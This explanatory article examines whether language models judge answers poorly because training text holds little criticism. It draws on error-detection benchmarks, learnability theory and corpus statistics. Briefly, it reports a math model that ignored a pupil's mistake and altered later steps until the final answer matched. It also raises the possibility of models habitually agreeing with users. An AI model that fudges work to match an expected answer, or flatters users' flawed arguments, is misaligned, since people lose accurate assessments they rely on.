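# Scarcity of criticism and marked errors in the text that trains language models

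## What is the claim that language models see too little criticism in training?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, most of which presents finished work. A textbook prints the solution to an exercise and leaves out the failed attempts, and a pupil's own attempt, with the teacher's corrections on it, seldom reaches the web. Language models often produce good answers but judge answers poorly, including their own, and some researchers attribute this weakness to how little criticism the models see in training.

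Training has two stages, and criticism could be too scarce in either. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, called a corpus. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on smaller sets of examples, preferences or rewards. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes both stages. The researchers started with models pretrained on a large corpus and fine-tuned them, which means they trained them further on examples of the wanted output, including critiques written by people.

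### The kinds of text

The equation 3(x − 2) = 12 has the solution x = 6. A common mistake is to expand the left side as 3x − 2, which gives x = 14/3. Substituting 14/3 into the original equation makes the left side 8, not 12. This exercise can appear in a corpus in several ways.

| Kind of text | The equation in that form |
|---|---|
| Finished answer, correct | 3x − 6 = 12, so 3x = 18 and x = 6. |
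| Finished answer, wrong and unmarked | 3x − 2 = 12, so 3x = 14 and x = 14/3. |
| Wrong answer with a bare verdict | 3x − 2 = 12, so 3x = 14 and x = 14/3. Incorrect. |
| Graded solution | The same wrong working, with "1 out of 3" beside it. |
| Step-level critique | The step 3x − 2 = 12 is wrong. The 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, so the left side is 3x − 6. |
| Error-correction text | 3x − 2 = 12. Wait, the 3 multiplies the 2 as well. So 3x − 6 = 12, and x = 6. |

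A finished answer leaves out discarded attempts, checks and any judgement of its quality, and it can be wrong. Pretraining raises the probability that the model assigns to whichever token comes next, by minimizing the sum, over all tokens, of −log p(token | the text before it). If one text completes an equation with 6 and another completes it with 14/3, training raises the probability of each answer in its own text, whether or not the equation is correct.

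A verdict is an explicit judgement that an answer or a step is correct or incorrect, with or without reasons. When "Incorrect" follows x = 14/3, the model has to predict that word too, and it does so better if it can tell that the solution fails. A graded solution carries a judge's score, and a step-level label is a verdict on a single step. A critique states what is right or wrong in another text, and why. To predict a critique well, a model also has to identify which parts are right or wrong and the reasons.

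Error-correction text contains a mistake, then its recognition, then its repair, usually in the same writer's voice. The recognition often begins with a word such as "Wait" or "However", and researchers count these correction markers as a rough sign that a corpus contains such text. Learning theorists use "negative example" for a statement that a learner sees labeled as wrong. The prevalence of a kind of text is its share of a corpus's documents or tokens. A critic is a model that developers have trained or prompted to judge answers and explain their faults.

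### How well models find errors

A model can correctly judge a solution wrong without reading its steps. For example, it can solve 3(x − 2) = 12 itself, get 6, and reject a solution that ends in 14/3. Tests that require the model to locate the first mistake are therefore more informative than tests that require only a verdict.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, went further by providing a correct reference solution, so that solving the problem was no longer part of the task. They asked six models to find the first wrong step in step-by-step solutions that contained an error. The test included 1,002 attempts at grade-school word problems and 2,077 solutions to harder problems from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions written by a language model. Picking a step at random succeeds 18.3% of the time on the easier set and 9.5% on the harder one. GPT-4o found the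 step in 54.5% and 39.3% of cases without the reference, and in 63.6% and 43.7% with it. Llama 3.1 405B solves 96.8% of the problems in the benchmark used for the easier set, but it found the first error in only 62.4% of that set's solutions with the reference.

The models struggled partly because they had to match the student's solution to the reference solution. A student may take six steps and use an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps without x. When each model first rewrote the reference in the student's style, most scores rose again, and Llama's score on the harder set went from 39.5% to 47.9%.

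Two of the six models are directly relevant to the scarcity claim. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, which Google tuned for teaching and feedback, did best with the reference, at 64.1% and 49.7%. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which its developers tuned to solve problems, solved them well, but on the easier set it located errors in 45.0% of cases without the reference and only 30.4% with it. In one case it left the pupil's mistake uncorrected and altered later steps until the final answer matched. We would expect this pattern if solving and judging need different practice, though the two models come from different companies and differ in far more than their tuning. A model's success at solving a problem was also only weakly associated with its success at finding the error in it, at below 0.2 on a scale where 0 means no association.

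Those scores are from 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 the weakness had shrunk a great deal on mathematics of that level. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an automatic judge on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark with human step annotations. The solutions came from the same two families of problem as the 2025 test. With the reference solution available, the model identified the exact wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and judged 97 of 100 sound ones correct. The samples differ, so comparing the two years' scores directly would mean little, but Theron's task was harder in one respect, because the 2025 models could assume that every solution contained a mistake. But four small open models, with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, still reported an average confidence of 95% or more at the step where their own solutions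 first went wrong.

Frontier models have more trouble with longer and harder arguments. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) had models judge 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics that experts had already marked. A rejection counted only if the model's reasons agreed with the experts'. The score was balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 93.8% of the valid proofs but correctly rejected only 35.0% of the invalid ones. If models see many finished proofs and few refuted ones in training, as the scarcity claim holds, we would expect this kind of leniency. A habit of agreeing with whatever users submit would produce much the same result.

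Scores vary widely between models. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, August 2026) tested single models on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems with a human label on every step. GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 had 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 69.5. About four in five of the steps that Opus 4.6 flagged were wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

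Part of the models' shortfall in finding errors comes from the task itself. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions, 107 of which contained a genuine error. Eight models, ranging in capability from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, identified the exact first false step in an average of 26.1% of the flawed solutions, and in 37.9% when given the correct answer. But human annotators often disagreed about where that step was, and in a pilot, two annotators chose the same one only 43% of the time. On the 19 solutions where the separate annotations and the final label all agreed, the models averaged 63.2% when given the correct answer.

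People are still better than language models at grading, at least as of October 2026. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 olympiad proofs and had two experts grade each one from 0 to 7. The experts agreed with each other at 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of 20 models agreed with the expert grades that closely.

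How well models detect errors also depends on the kind of error. In the tests of *MAMath-Bench* (2026), also from October, several systems detected plainly wrong and repeated steps with very high accuracy. All of them caught fewer than about a third of redundant steps, and most caught almost none of the steps that the researchers had swapped out of order. A slip like 3x − 2 = 12 is easy to catch because it is visible in a single line. By late 2026, the weaknesses that need explaining are mostly that models miss errors visible only in the context of the whole argument, and that several strong models tend to accept flawed arguments.

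### Three versions of the claim

"Too little criticism" can mean that critique is rare in pretraining text, that it is rare in post-training data, or that it is common enough but comes in forms that don't help a model learn to judge.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), a study of models trained on synthetic school arithmetic, states the pretraining version of the claim most explicitly. It calls solutions in which a mistake is immediately followed by its correction "retry data", and argues for "the necessity of adding retry data to the pretrain data" if models are truly to learn to correct errors. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked the related question of whether "modifying a model's pretraining distribution" to include more verification (systematic checking of intermediate results) and more backtracking (explicit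 revision of an approach after an error) would help. They contrast both habits with the linear reasoning they regard as typical of language models, which proceeds from start to finish without going back.

For post-training, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, attributes a failure of self-correction to the finding that "supervised fine-tuning datasets lack error-correction sequences", and supports this with counts of correction markers. Tsui also believes that the models already have the ability to correct errors and that the missing examples only leave it unused, so the paper is also evidence for a rival explanation. An earlier survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, also points to post-training. It concluded that the bottleneck in self-correction is producing feedback, more than acting on it, and that large-scale fine-tuning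 makes self-correction work.

These statements are mainly about error-correction text, in which a writer repairs work in progress, while the broader claim is about critique, in which a reader assesses finished work. Both kinds of text contain a mistake and the reason it is one. But a correction such as "Wait, the 3 multiplies the 2 as well" comes one line after the mistake, whereas a grader finds the mistake in a finished page, perhaps with four correct deductions based on it. Evidence that one kind of text helps does not automatically apply to the other.

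The version about form has fewer outright advocates. Its nearest support is a general argument about errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which holds that pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its training text and that this fitting itself produces errors. The same reasoning can be applied to criticism. Web forums are full of people telling each other that they are wrong, and a model fitted to a forum learns when such remarks appear, such as after a rude post or late in a quarrel. Whether the post really was wrong helps with the prediction only to the extent that the forum's users tended to be right. A bare "Incorrect" has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a model may learn to predict it from clumsy notation or an unlikely-looking fraction such as 14/3. A critique that names the mistaken step and gives the relevant rule leaves less room for such shortcuts.

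### Predictions that separate the claim from its rivals

If models judge solutions poorly because they see too little criticism, then adding critique text should improve judging more than solving, and the gain should grow with the amount added. One test would train several copies of a model on corpora of equal size, since more text of almost any kind improves a model. Each successive corpus would replace a larger share d of the finished answers, starting from zero, with critiques of solutions to the same problems. Let S(d) be the share of test problems that a copy solves, and J(d) the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first mistake when given the reference solution. The claim predicts that J(d) − J(0) exceeds S(d) − S(0), and that J rises with d until critique is no longer scarce.

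The test must also count false alarms, because a model trained on criticism may flag errors that aren't there. Kong and colleagues faced this risk when they gathered about 2,000 expert annotations to train their own verifier. Most of the difficult proofs they had selected contained errors, which would have biased the verifier towards rejecting any proof, so they added about 1,200 repaired and correct proofs.

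Rival explanations predict different curves for J as critiques are added to training. If the fault lies in the training objective, as the argument about fitting suggests, extra critiques give the model another genre to imitate, and it will likely produce more criticism that sounds convincing while J hardly changes. If the model already has the ability but doesn't use it, a few critiques, or even a cue without training, should produce most of the gain, and J should level off early. Judging may also improve with general ability, whatever the corpus contains. The evidence for this is mixed. Kong and colleagues found that better provers were generally better at rejecting invalid proofs, whereas Srivatsa and colleagues found little connection between solving a given problem and locating the error in a solution to it.

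The versions of the claim also differ on how much adding critiques should help. If pretraining lacks criticism, adding critiques only in post-training should recover just part of the loss. If post-training lacks it, a modest addition to the fine-tuning set should help a lot, but the idle-ability explanation predicts the same result. Tsui reports a large improvement from fine-tuning on 5,306 error-correction examples. A few thousand examples can hardly build a skill from nothing, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of what the model needed. Measuring how improvement varies with the number of examples would help to settle this, but Kamoi and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet explored small training sets.

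The version about form leads to the most distinctive prediction. Adding ten thousand bare "Incorrect"s should do little, while replacing ten thousand existing ones with critiques that identify the faulty step and explain why it is wrong should raise J, even though the number of verdicts stays the same. Kong and colleagues' verifier offers some support. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model that had rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs, on expert analyses that located the fatal error, and rewarded it for matching the experts' reasoning. The finished system scored an F1 of 82.1 for its verdicts on held-out proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5. But it also reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings find it valid, so the result cannot be attributed to the annotations alone.

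## Why would a learner need wrong examples and verdicts?

The scarcity claim assumes that a learner can get something from verdicts that it can't get from any number of finished answers. Learning theorists have studied a formal version of this assumption since the 1960s, asking what a learner can eventually work out from an endless stream of correct examples with no corrections.

### Learning from correct examples alone

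E. Mark Gold set up the standard model in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). He treats a language as any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements of arithmetic. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives the target's strings one at a time, in any order and with any number of repeats, as long as every string appears at least once. After each string, it guesses which candidate is the target. It "identifies the language in the limit" if, from some point on, its guesses are all the same and correct, though it doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

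Gold also considered a richer source of data, an "informant", which labels every possible string as inside or outside the target language. With an informant, a learner can identify any context-sensitive language, a very broad class. With correct strings alone, it cannot even identify all the regular languages, the simple patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) explain in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that a learner can identify every finite language from correct strings alone by always guessing the set of strings it has seen so far. But if the candidates also include a single infinite language, no learner can identify them all.

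A learner that sees only correct strings cannot tell from them that it has overgeneralized, because every correct string also belongs to its larger guess. If its guess is too small, it will eventually receive a string that the guess leaves out. The problem depends on how the candidate languages are related, not on how complex any one of them is, as Johnson (2004) points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* against several misreadings of Gold. If no two candidates share a string, one example is enough to identify the target, however complicated the candidates are.

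In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from correct strings. Each language L in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite set T of its strings such that no candidate containing all of T is a proper subset of L (a set inside L that lacks some of its strings). Once the learner has seen T, it can guess L without the risk that the true language is a smaller one inside L. For example, let the candidates be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, since the only candidates that contain it are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a proper subset of the multiples of 6. The learner can always guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.

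Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's data but changed the task. Their learner doesn't have to name the target, only to produce new strings that belong to it. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list that can be numbered L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. In one of their examples, identification is impossible but generation is easy. The candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences of integers, some with a starting point (such as 4, 7, 10, …) and some running forever in both directions. An adversary, an imagined opponent who chooses the order of the data, can always defeat identification. It counts upwards until the learner guesses that the sequence has a starting point, then shows a number below that point, and repeats this forever. To generate, the learner waits until it has seen two different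 numbers, then adds the greatest common divisor of all the differences between the numbers seen to the largest one. The result always belongs to the target.

Correct examples are therefore enough for a learner to produce valid strings, but often not enough for it to tell valid strings from invalid ones. This is the closest theoretical parallel to a model that writes good answers but judges them poorly.

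*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm loses variety as it learns. It starts with invalid strings, gradually corrects itself, and ends up generating from an ever smaller part of the target language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that such a loss is unavoidable for any collection of languages that a learner can't identify from valid examples alone. For these collections, no generator in a broad class, which includes models that predict one token at a time, can eventually produce all of the target's unseen strings and nothing else. If the learner also receives strings labeled as outside the target, this becomes possible for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training may supply such labels.

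### Detecting false statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to judging whether a language model hallucinates, meaning that it can output plausible but false statements. The target K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of everything the language model can output. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether any statement belongs to a particular candidate for K or to G. After each example, it must decide whether G contains anything outside K. It succeeds if its answers are correct from some point on, for every possible target, model and order of examples.

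Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists if and only if a learner can identify the target in Gold's sense. In one half of the proof, they build a detector from a learner. The detector takes the learner's current guess at K and searches a longer and longer list of statements for one that is in G but not in the guess. Once the guess is right, the search eventually finds a hallucination if G contains one.

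The other half builds a learner from a detector. The learner keeps only the candidates that contain every true statement seen so far, which eventually rules out any that are missing part of K. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that candidate were a language model's output. A candidate larger than K contains false statements, so the detector eventually rejects it. The earliest candidate on the list to pass both checks is K. The detector would therefore let the learner reject guesses that are too large, which it can't do from correct examples alone.

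In the other main result, the data consist of every possible statement, each labeled true or false. A detector then exists for every countable collection. It classifies the model as sound until it receives a statement that is labeled false and that the model can output, and from then on it classifies the model as faulty. This works because a faulty model can output at least one false statement, and that statement will eventually arrive with its label.

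### A worked example with whole numbers

Let the statements be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and call a number true if it belongs to the target set. The target could be {1, …, n} for any n, or the set of all whole numbers. The model under test outputs every whole number. It is sound if the target is the set of all whole numbers. If the target is {1, …, n}, the model is faulty because it outputs n + 1, which is false.

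This collection fails Angluin's condition. Any finite set T that we propose as a tell-tale for the whole numbers has a largest member m, and {1, …, m} contains T while being smaller than the set of all whole numbers. An adversary can exploit this against any detector that sees only true numbers:

1. It shows 1 again and again until the detector answers "faulty". The detector must do so eventually, since an endless run of 1s is a legitimate presentation of {1}.
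2. It shows 2, 3, 4 and so on until the detector answers "sound". The detector must do this too, since counting forever is a legitimate presentation of all the whole numbers.
3. If the count has reached 5, it repeats 5 until the detector answers "faulty" again, which is the right answer for {1, …, 5}. Then it resumes counting from 6, and continues in this way forever.

If every one of these waits ends, the detector keeps changing its answer forever. It never settles on "sound", which is the right answer because the data then include every whole number. If one of the waits never ends, the detector is stuck on the wrong answer for the data it is receiving. Suppose a detector answers "faulty" whenever ten examples have gone by without a new number. The adversary can show each number eleven times, and the detector will switch back and forth. Waiting for ten thousand examples instead of ten only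 slows the switching.

If the detector has seen 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then receives one label, "6 is false", it can conclude that the model is faulty, because the model outputs 6. No later example can change that. The label also rules out the set of all whole numbers and every set {1, …, n} that includes 6. Since the detector has already seen 5, the target must be {1, …, 5}, which it could not have established by seeing 5 repeatedly without the label.

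A label can prove that a model outputs something false, but nothing can prove that it never does. If every whole number is true, a detector that sees labeled examples is right to answer "sound" from the start, but even after a million examples it can't rule out that a later one will be labeled false. To prove a fault, the label must be for something the model outputs. If the model outputs only 1 to 7, a label marking 9 as false doesn't show whether 6 and 7 are true.

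Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and state that no detector exists for that collection. This is a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the examples identifies the target, so a detector exists by their theorem. The mistake doesn't affect their proofs.

How much can be learned from one verdict depends on how the candidates are organized. In the example, "6 is false" implies that 7, 8 and every larger number are false too. Suppose instead that the truth could be all the whole numbers with any finite set of exceptions, that the exceptions are 3 and 8, and that the model outputs every number but 3. The model is wrong about 8, and the detector can't learn this from the label "3 is false" because it needs a label on 8 itself. Much of school algebra is like the first case, because a learner that understands why 3(x − 2) is not 3x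 − 2 can reject the same mistake in every other exercise. Dates, names and other isolated facts are like the second case, and each needs its own verdict.

### How errors in writing relate to errors in classification

Gold's framework was popular until the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning (Shafer 2021, *Language Identification in the Limit*). In that tradition, the learner has a limited sample and may make some mistakes, and theorists study how many. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, takes this approach, deriving a minimum error rate for a pretrained model without an adversary or an infinite stream.

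They divide the plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training distribution p contains only valid strings, and the model has learned a distribution p̂ that approximates it. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to strings in E. They compare this with the model's performance on an imaginary test called "Is It Valid?". Half of the test items come from p, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The model serves as the classifier. It counts a string x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as invalid otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of items it gets wrong. Then

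err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. When the model answers prompts, this ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability of A under the model and its probability in the training data, where A is the set of strings that the classifier counts as valid. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the two probabilities differed, the training loss could still be reduced by multiplying the probabilities of all the strings in A by a common factor and rescaling so that everything sums to 1.

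The paper's main example is birthdays. Ignoring leap years, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose the model has no information about the person and gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It is correct about the wrong dates but mistaken about the right one, so err_iiv is 1/2. The set A is empty, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%. For a famous person whose right date has a probability of 99%, the classifier makes no mistakes and the bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the model's error rate.

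Kalai and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts three terms from this bound. One is δ, which measures miscalibration, another depends on the number of possible wrong answers, and the third is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a hundred million examples, the 20% bound falls to about 18%, and with one million it falls to about 8%. These bounds apply to calibrated models. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure need not make any errors, but it no longer matches the distribution of its training text.

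This result supports the scarcity claim less than it might seem to. Because each person has exactly one birthday, a correct statement of it rules out the other 364 dates, while the verdict "it isn't 8 August" rules out only one. No candidate list of everyone's birthdays is a proper subset of another, so Angluin's condition holds, and by the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues a detector could in principle learn from true statements alone. Models get birthdays wrong because the corpus contains too few birthdays. More criticism would help with problems like the whole-number example, where correct examples never show where the boundary is.

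Rearranging the inequality shows that err_iiv is at most half the sum of err, |V|/|E| and δ. So if a model answers birthday questions wrongly 2% of the time and its δ is 1%, its probabilities misclassify at most about 1.6% of the items in the test. A model trained only on finished answers can therefore have some ability to tell right from wrong without having seen any verdicts. However, the errors in the test are random, and x = 14/3 is a much more tempting answer to 3(x − 2) = 12 than a random number would be. Also, when a user asks whether an answer is correct, the model replies with a sentence, which need not reflect the probability it would give to the answer itself.

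### Do the theorems apply to real training data?

The problem in the worked example remains when the data are random. The example's adversary waits for the detector's answers before choosing its data, and nobody compiles a web corpus that way. But Angluin showed in 1988 that collections that are unidentifiable against an adversary remain so when the examples are independent random draws. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened this result, and Karbasi and colleagues state that their own theorems also hold for random data.

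But in these results the learner has to cope with every possible distribution, including one in which 6 is true but almost never comes up. A learner that knows something about the distribution can learn from which examples are missing. Suppose each whole number is half as common as the one before it. If all of them are true, numbers above 5 make up 1/32 of the data, and the chance that 200 examples include none of them is less than 1 in 500. So if 200 examples include nothing above 5, a detector can reasonably bet that 6 is false.

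Linguists call this indirect negative evidence and have long argued over whether it explains how children learn grammar with little correction. Johnson notes that it can't get around Gold's theorem, which covers every possible learner, including those that draw conclusions from silence. But Johnson thinks the theorem may have little practical significance, because the environments in which learners fail may never occur in normal life.

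Pretraining similarly lets a model learn from what is missing from the text. Probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of the text that occurs lowers the probability of everything else. A model can therefore learn that an answer is unlikely without seeing anyone reject it. We expect this to work badly for true statements that are rare and for mistakes that are common in the corpus.

The phrase "in the limit" is a further reason for caution, since it makes some problems look harder than they are and others easier. The impossibility theorem depends on models with infinitely many outputs, but real models have a maximum output length, so the set G is finite, though enormous. If the detector knows the maximum length, it can work from true statements alone, answering "faulty" until every possible output of the model has appeared among them and "sound" after that. This detector is eventually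 right, but it is useless because it treats every true sentence as false until someone writes it down.

The theorem about labeled examples has the same weakness. Its detector recognizes a false statement only when the label for that statement arrives. It can't judge statements that nobody has labeled, which is what we want a critic to do. For the same reason, the theorem shows no advantage for critiques over bare verdicts. A learner that has to generalize from a few labels would surely gain from reasons, since "nothing above 5 is true" covers infinitely many cases. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and how much computation it takes. The theorems also assume that the learner has unlimited memory, though some theorists have begun to relax that assumption for generation, as in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026).

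Web text also contains plenty of false statements that nobody has marked, while the theorems assume that every example presented as true is true. Karbasi and colleagues made this assumption on purpose, so that their impossibility result would reflect the difficulty of the task and not the quality of the data. That justifies the assumption for the impossibility result, but not for the positive one. If a confused forum user posts "4 is false" and the detector takes it as a label, the detector will call a sound model faulty forever. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

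They regard a stream of correct examples as a fair picture of pretraining, but we think this understates what a corpus can contain. The sentence "x = 14/3 is wrong, because the 3 multiplies the 2 as well" is true, so it could appear in a stream of only true statements, yet it labels a false statement as false. When such sentences reach the corpus, pretraining supplies the negative examples that the theorems call for. The practical question is how many of these sentences real corpora contain, and how often they concern the mistakes that models make.

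## How much criticism do training corpora contain?

No one seems to have published a direct count of the critiques or verdicts in a pretraining corpus, although researchers labeled billions of web pages by topic, format and quality in 2025 and 2026. The available indirect evidence consists of counts of checking and backtracking in mathematical web pages, the shares of web text that come from forums, comment sections and reviews, and counts of correction markers in post-training datasets. All of it concerns open data, because developers seldom disclose what their own corpora contain.

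### Checking and backtracking in mathematical pages

Gandhi and colleagues came closest to a direct count. They drew 200,000 documents at random from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages, and had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, count the instances of verification and backtracking in each one. The model answered a separate question for each behavior, with examples such as "This approach won't work because..." for backtracking. The researchers plot the average counts per document, but in the text they write only that such behaviors "appear infrequently".

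Sampling error is small in a sample this large. If 1% of mathematical pages contained backtracking, a random sample of 200,000 pages would almost always give a figure between 0.95% and 1.05%. The larger uncertainty is whether the model recognized the behaviors correctly, and Gandhi and colleagues report no comparison with human labels.

Neither behavior is quite the same as criticism. A textbook solution that ends with "Check: 3(6 − 2) = 12" contains a verification but no mistake. Backtracking is closer because it follows a failed approach, but a failed approach need not be an error. A student who looks for whole-number factors of a quadratic, finds none and switches to the formula has done nothing wrong. Both behaviors are also things writers do with their own work, so it is unclear how the model would have counted a teacher's comments on a pupil's solution.

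An average also doesn't show how the behavior is distributed. An average of 0.1 instances per document could mean that one document in ten contains a single instance of backtracking, or that one in a thousand is a long discussion with a hundred changes of approach. Behavior that appears "infrequently" may still appear often enough for a model to learn it. Gandhi and colleagues' evidence on that point comes from a training experiment, not from the count.

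### Forums, comment sections and reviews

People often criticize each other's reasoning in conversation, so the amount of conversational text in a corpus is a rough guide to where criticism might be. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats such as tutorials, news articles and Q&A forums. They took the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and first removed junk and duplicates. They used a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to label 100,000 pages, then trained a much smaller model on those labels to label the whole corpus.

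They also applied two widely used quality filters to the same corpus, keeping about 30 billion of the best-scoring tokens with each. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them by resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives each format's share of the tokens, with approximate amounts in brackets.

| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
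|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% (16.6 billion) | 4.4% (1.3 billion) | 12.4% (3.7 billion) |
| User reviews | 1.9% (3.8 billion) | 0.2% (0.06 billion) | 1.2% (0.4 billion) |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% (1.6 billion) | 1.2% (0.4 billion) | 2.6% (0.8 billion) |

Both filters increase the share of Q&A forums, which suggests that filtering doesn't simply remove criticism. But both reduce the number of Q&A pages, because they discard about 85% of the corpus. Q&A pages are three times as common in the DCLM-fasttext selection as in the unfiltered text, but there are only half as many of them. The filters differ most on comment sections, whose share falls by about half under FineWeb-Edu and rises by half under DCLM-fasttext.

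A format label doesn't show whether a page contains a critique. On one page labelled as a Q&A forum, someone asks how to solve 3(x − 2) = 12 and receives a finished answer. On another with the same label, a pupil posts the working that led to 14/3 and asks what went wrong, and the reply points out the faulty step. A product review gives a verdict with reasons, but a reviewer who writes "the handle broke after a week" is judging an object and doesn't have to check anyone's reasoning.

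Critiques also appear in other formats. A blog post about a flawed proof would probably count as a personal blog, the largest format at 22.9% of the corpus, and an essay criticizing someone's argument could count as nonfiction writing, at 6.6%. Each page gets one label, for its most prominent format, so a tutorial with reader corrections underneath is labeled a tutorial.

Comment sections, reviews and Q&A forums together make up 11% of the corpus. If one token in a thousand on those pages belonged to a critique of someone's reasoning, such critiques would make up about 0.01% of the corpus, and if one in ten did, about 1%. We can't tell from the format shares which estimate is closer.

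The shares are even less informative about technical subjects. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent overall. If they were exactly independent, Q&A forums about science and technology, the topic that includes mathematics, would make up about 0.03% of the corpus (0.8% × 4.1%), or around 66 million tokens. The real figure is probably higher, since people seem more likely to take a technical question to a Q&A forum than a question about fashion.

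Small categories are also sensitive to labeling errors. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small model assigned the same format 91.8% of the time. If the small model mislabeled 1% of personal blogs as Q&A forums, that error alone would add 0.23 percentage points to the Q&A forum share, which was measured at 0.8%.

### Correction markers in post-training data

Tsui counted how often seven correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") appear in eight post-training datasets. Five of the datasets are general collections of instructions and answers. Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3 consist of reasoning traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes before it answers.

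| Dataset | Median markers per example | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, OpenHermes 2.5, Infinity-Instruct, UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 mixture (each) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 278 | 326 |

The counts are per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, which explains part of the gap. If markers occurred at random, an average of one marker per four answers would produce the percentiles in the first row. For answers of about 250 words, that is one marker per 1,000 words. At that rate, a trace would need 30,000 words to contain 30 markers and 170,000 words to contain 170. Few traces are that long, so markers must also be much more frequent per word in traces.

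But a marker is not always a correction. "But" often introduces a contrast, as in "But the second method is faster". *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a study of how reasoning models check their work, uses a prompt to separate attempts to check or repair an earlier result from the exploration of another strategy. "Alternatively, we could divide both sides by 3 first" belongs to the second group, since it doesn't imply that anything was wrong. Even a real check may only confirm a result, as in "Wait, is that right? 3(6 − 2) = 12, yes." A trace with 170 markers may therefore contain few corrections.

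Text can also contain criticism without using any of the seven markers. The verdict "Incorrect", the grade "1 out of 3" and the critique "The step 3x − 2 = 12 is wrong" contain none of them. UltraFeedback consists of answers that a model has scored and commented on, yet its median is 0. Either the comments seldom use these words or the count left the comments out. We think Tsui's numbers are good evidence that ordinary instruction sets contain little visible self-correction, but we can learn almost nothing from them about critiques of other people's work.

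The s1K-1.1 dataset has a median of 0, although it was built to train reasoning and we would expect it to resemble the two sets of traces. Perhaps the count covered only the final answers and not the reasoning before them. Tsui doesn't discuss the exception.

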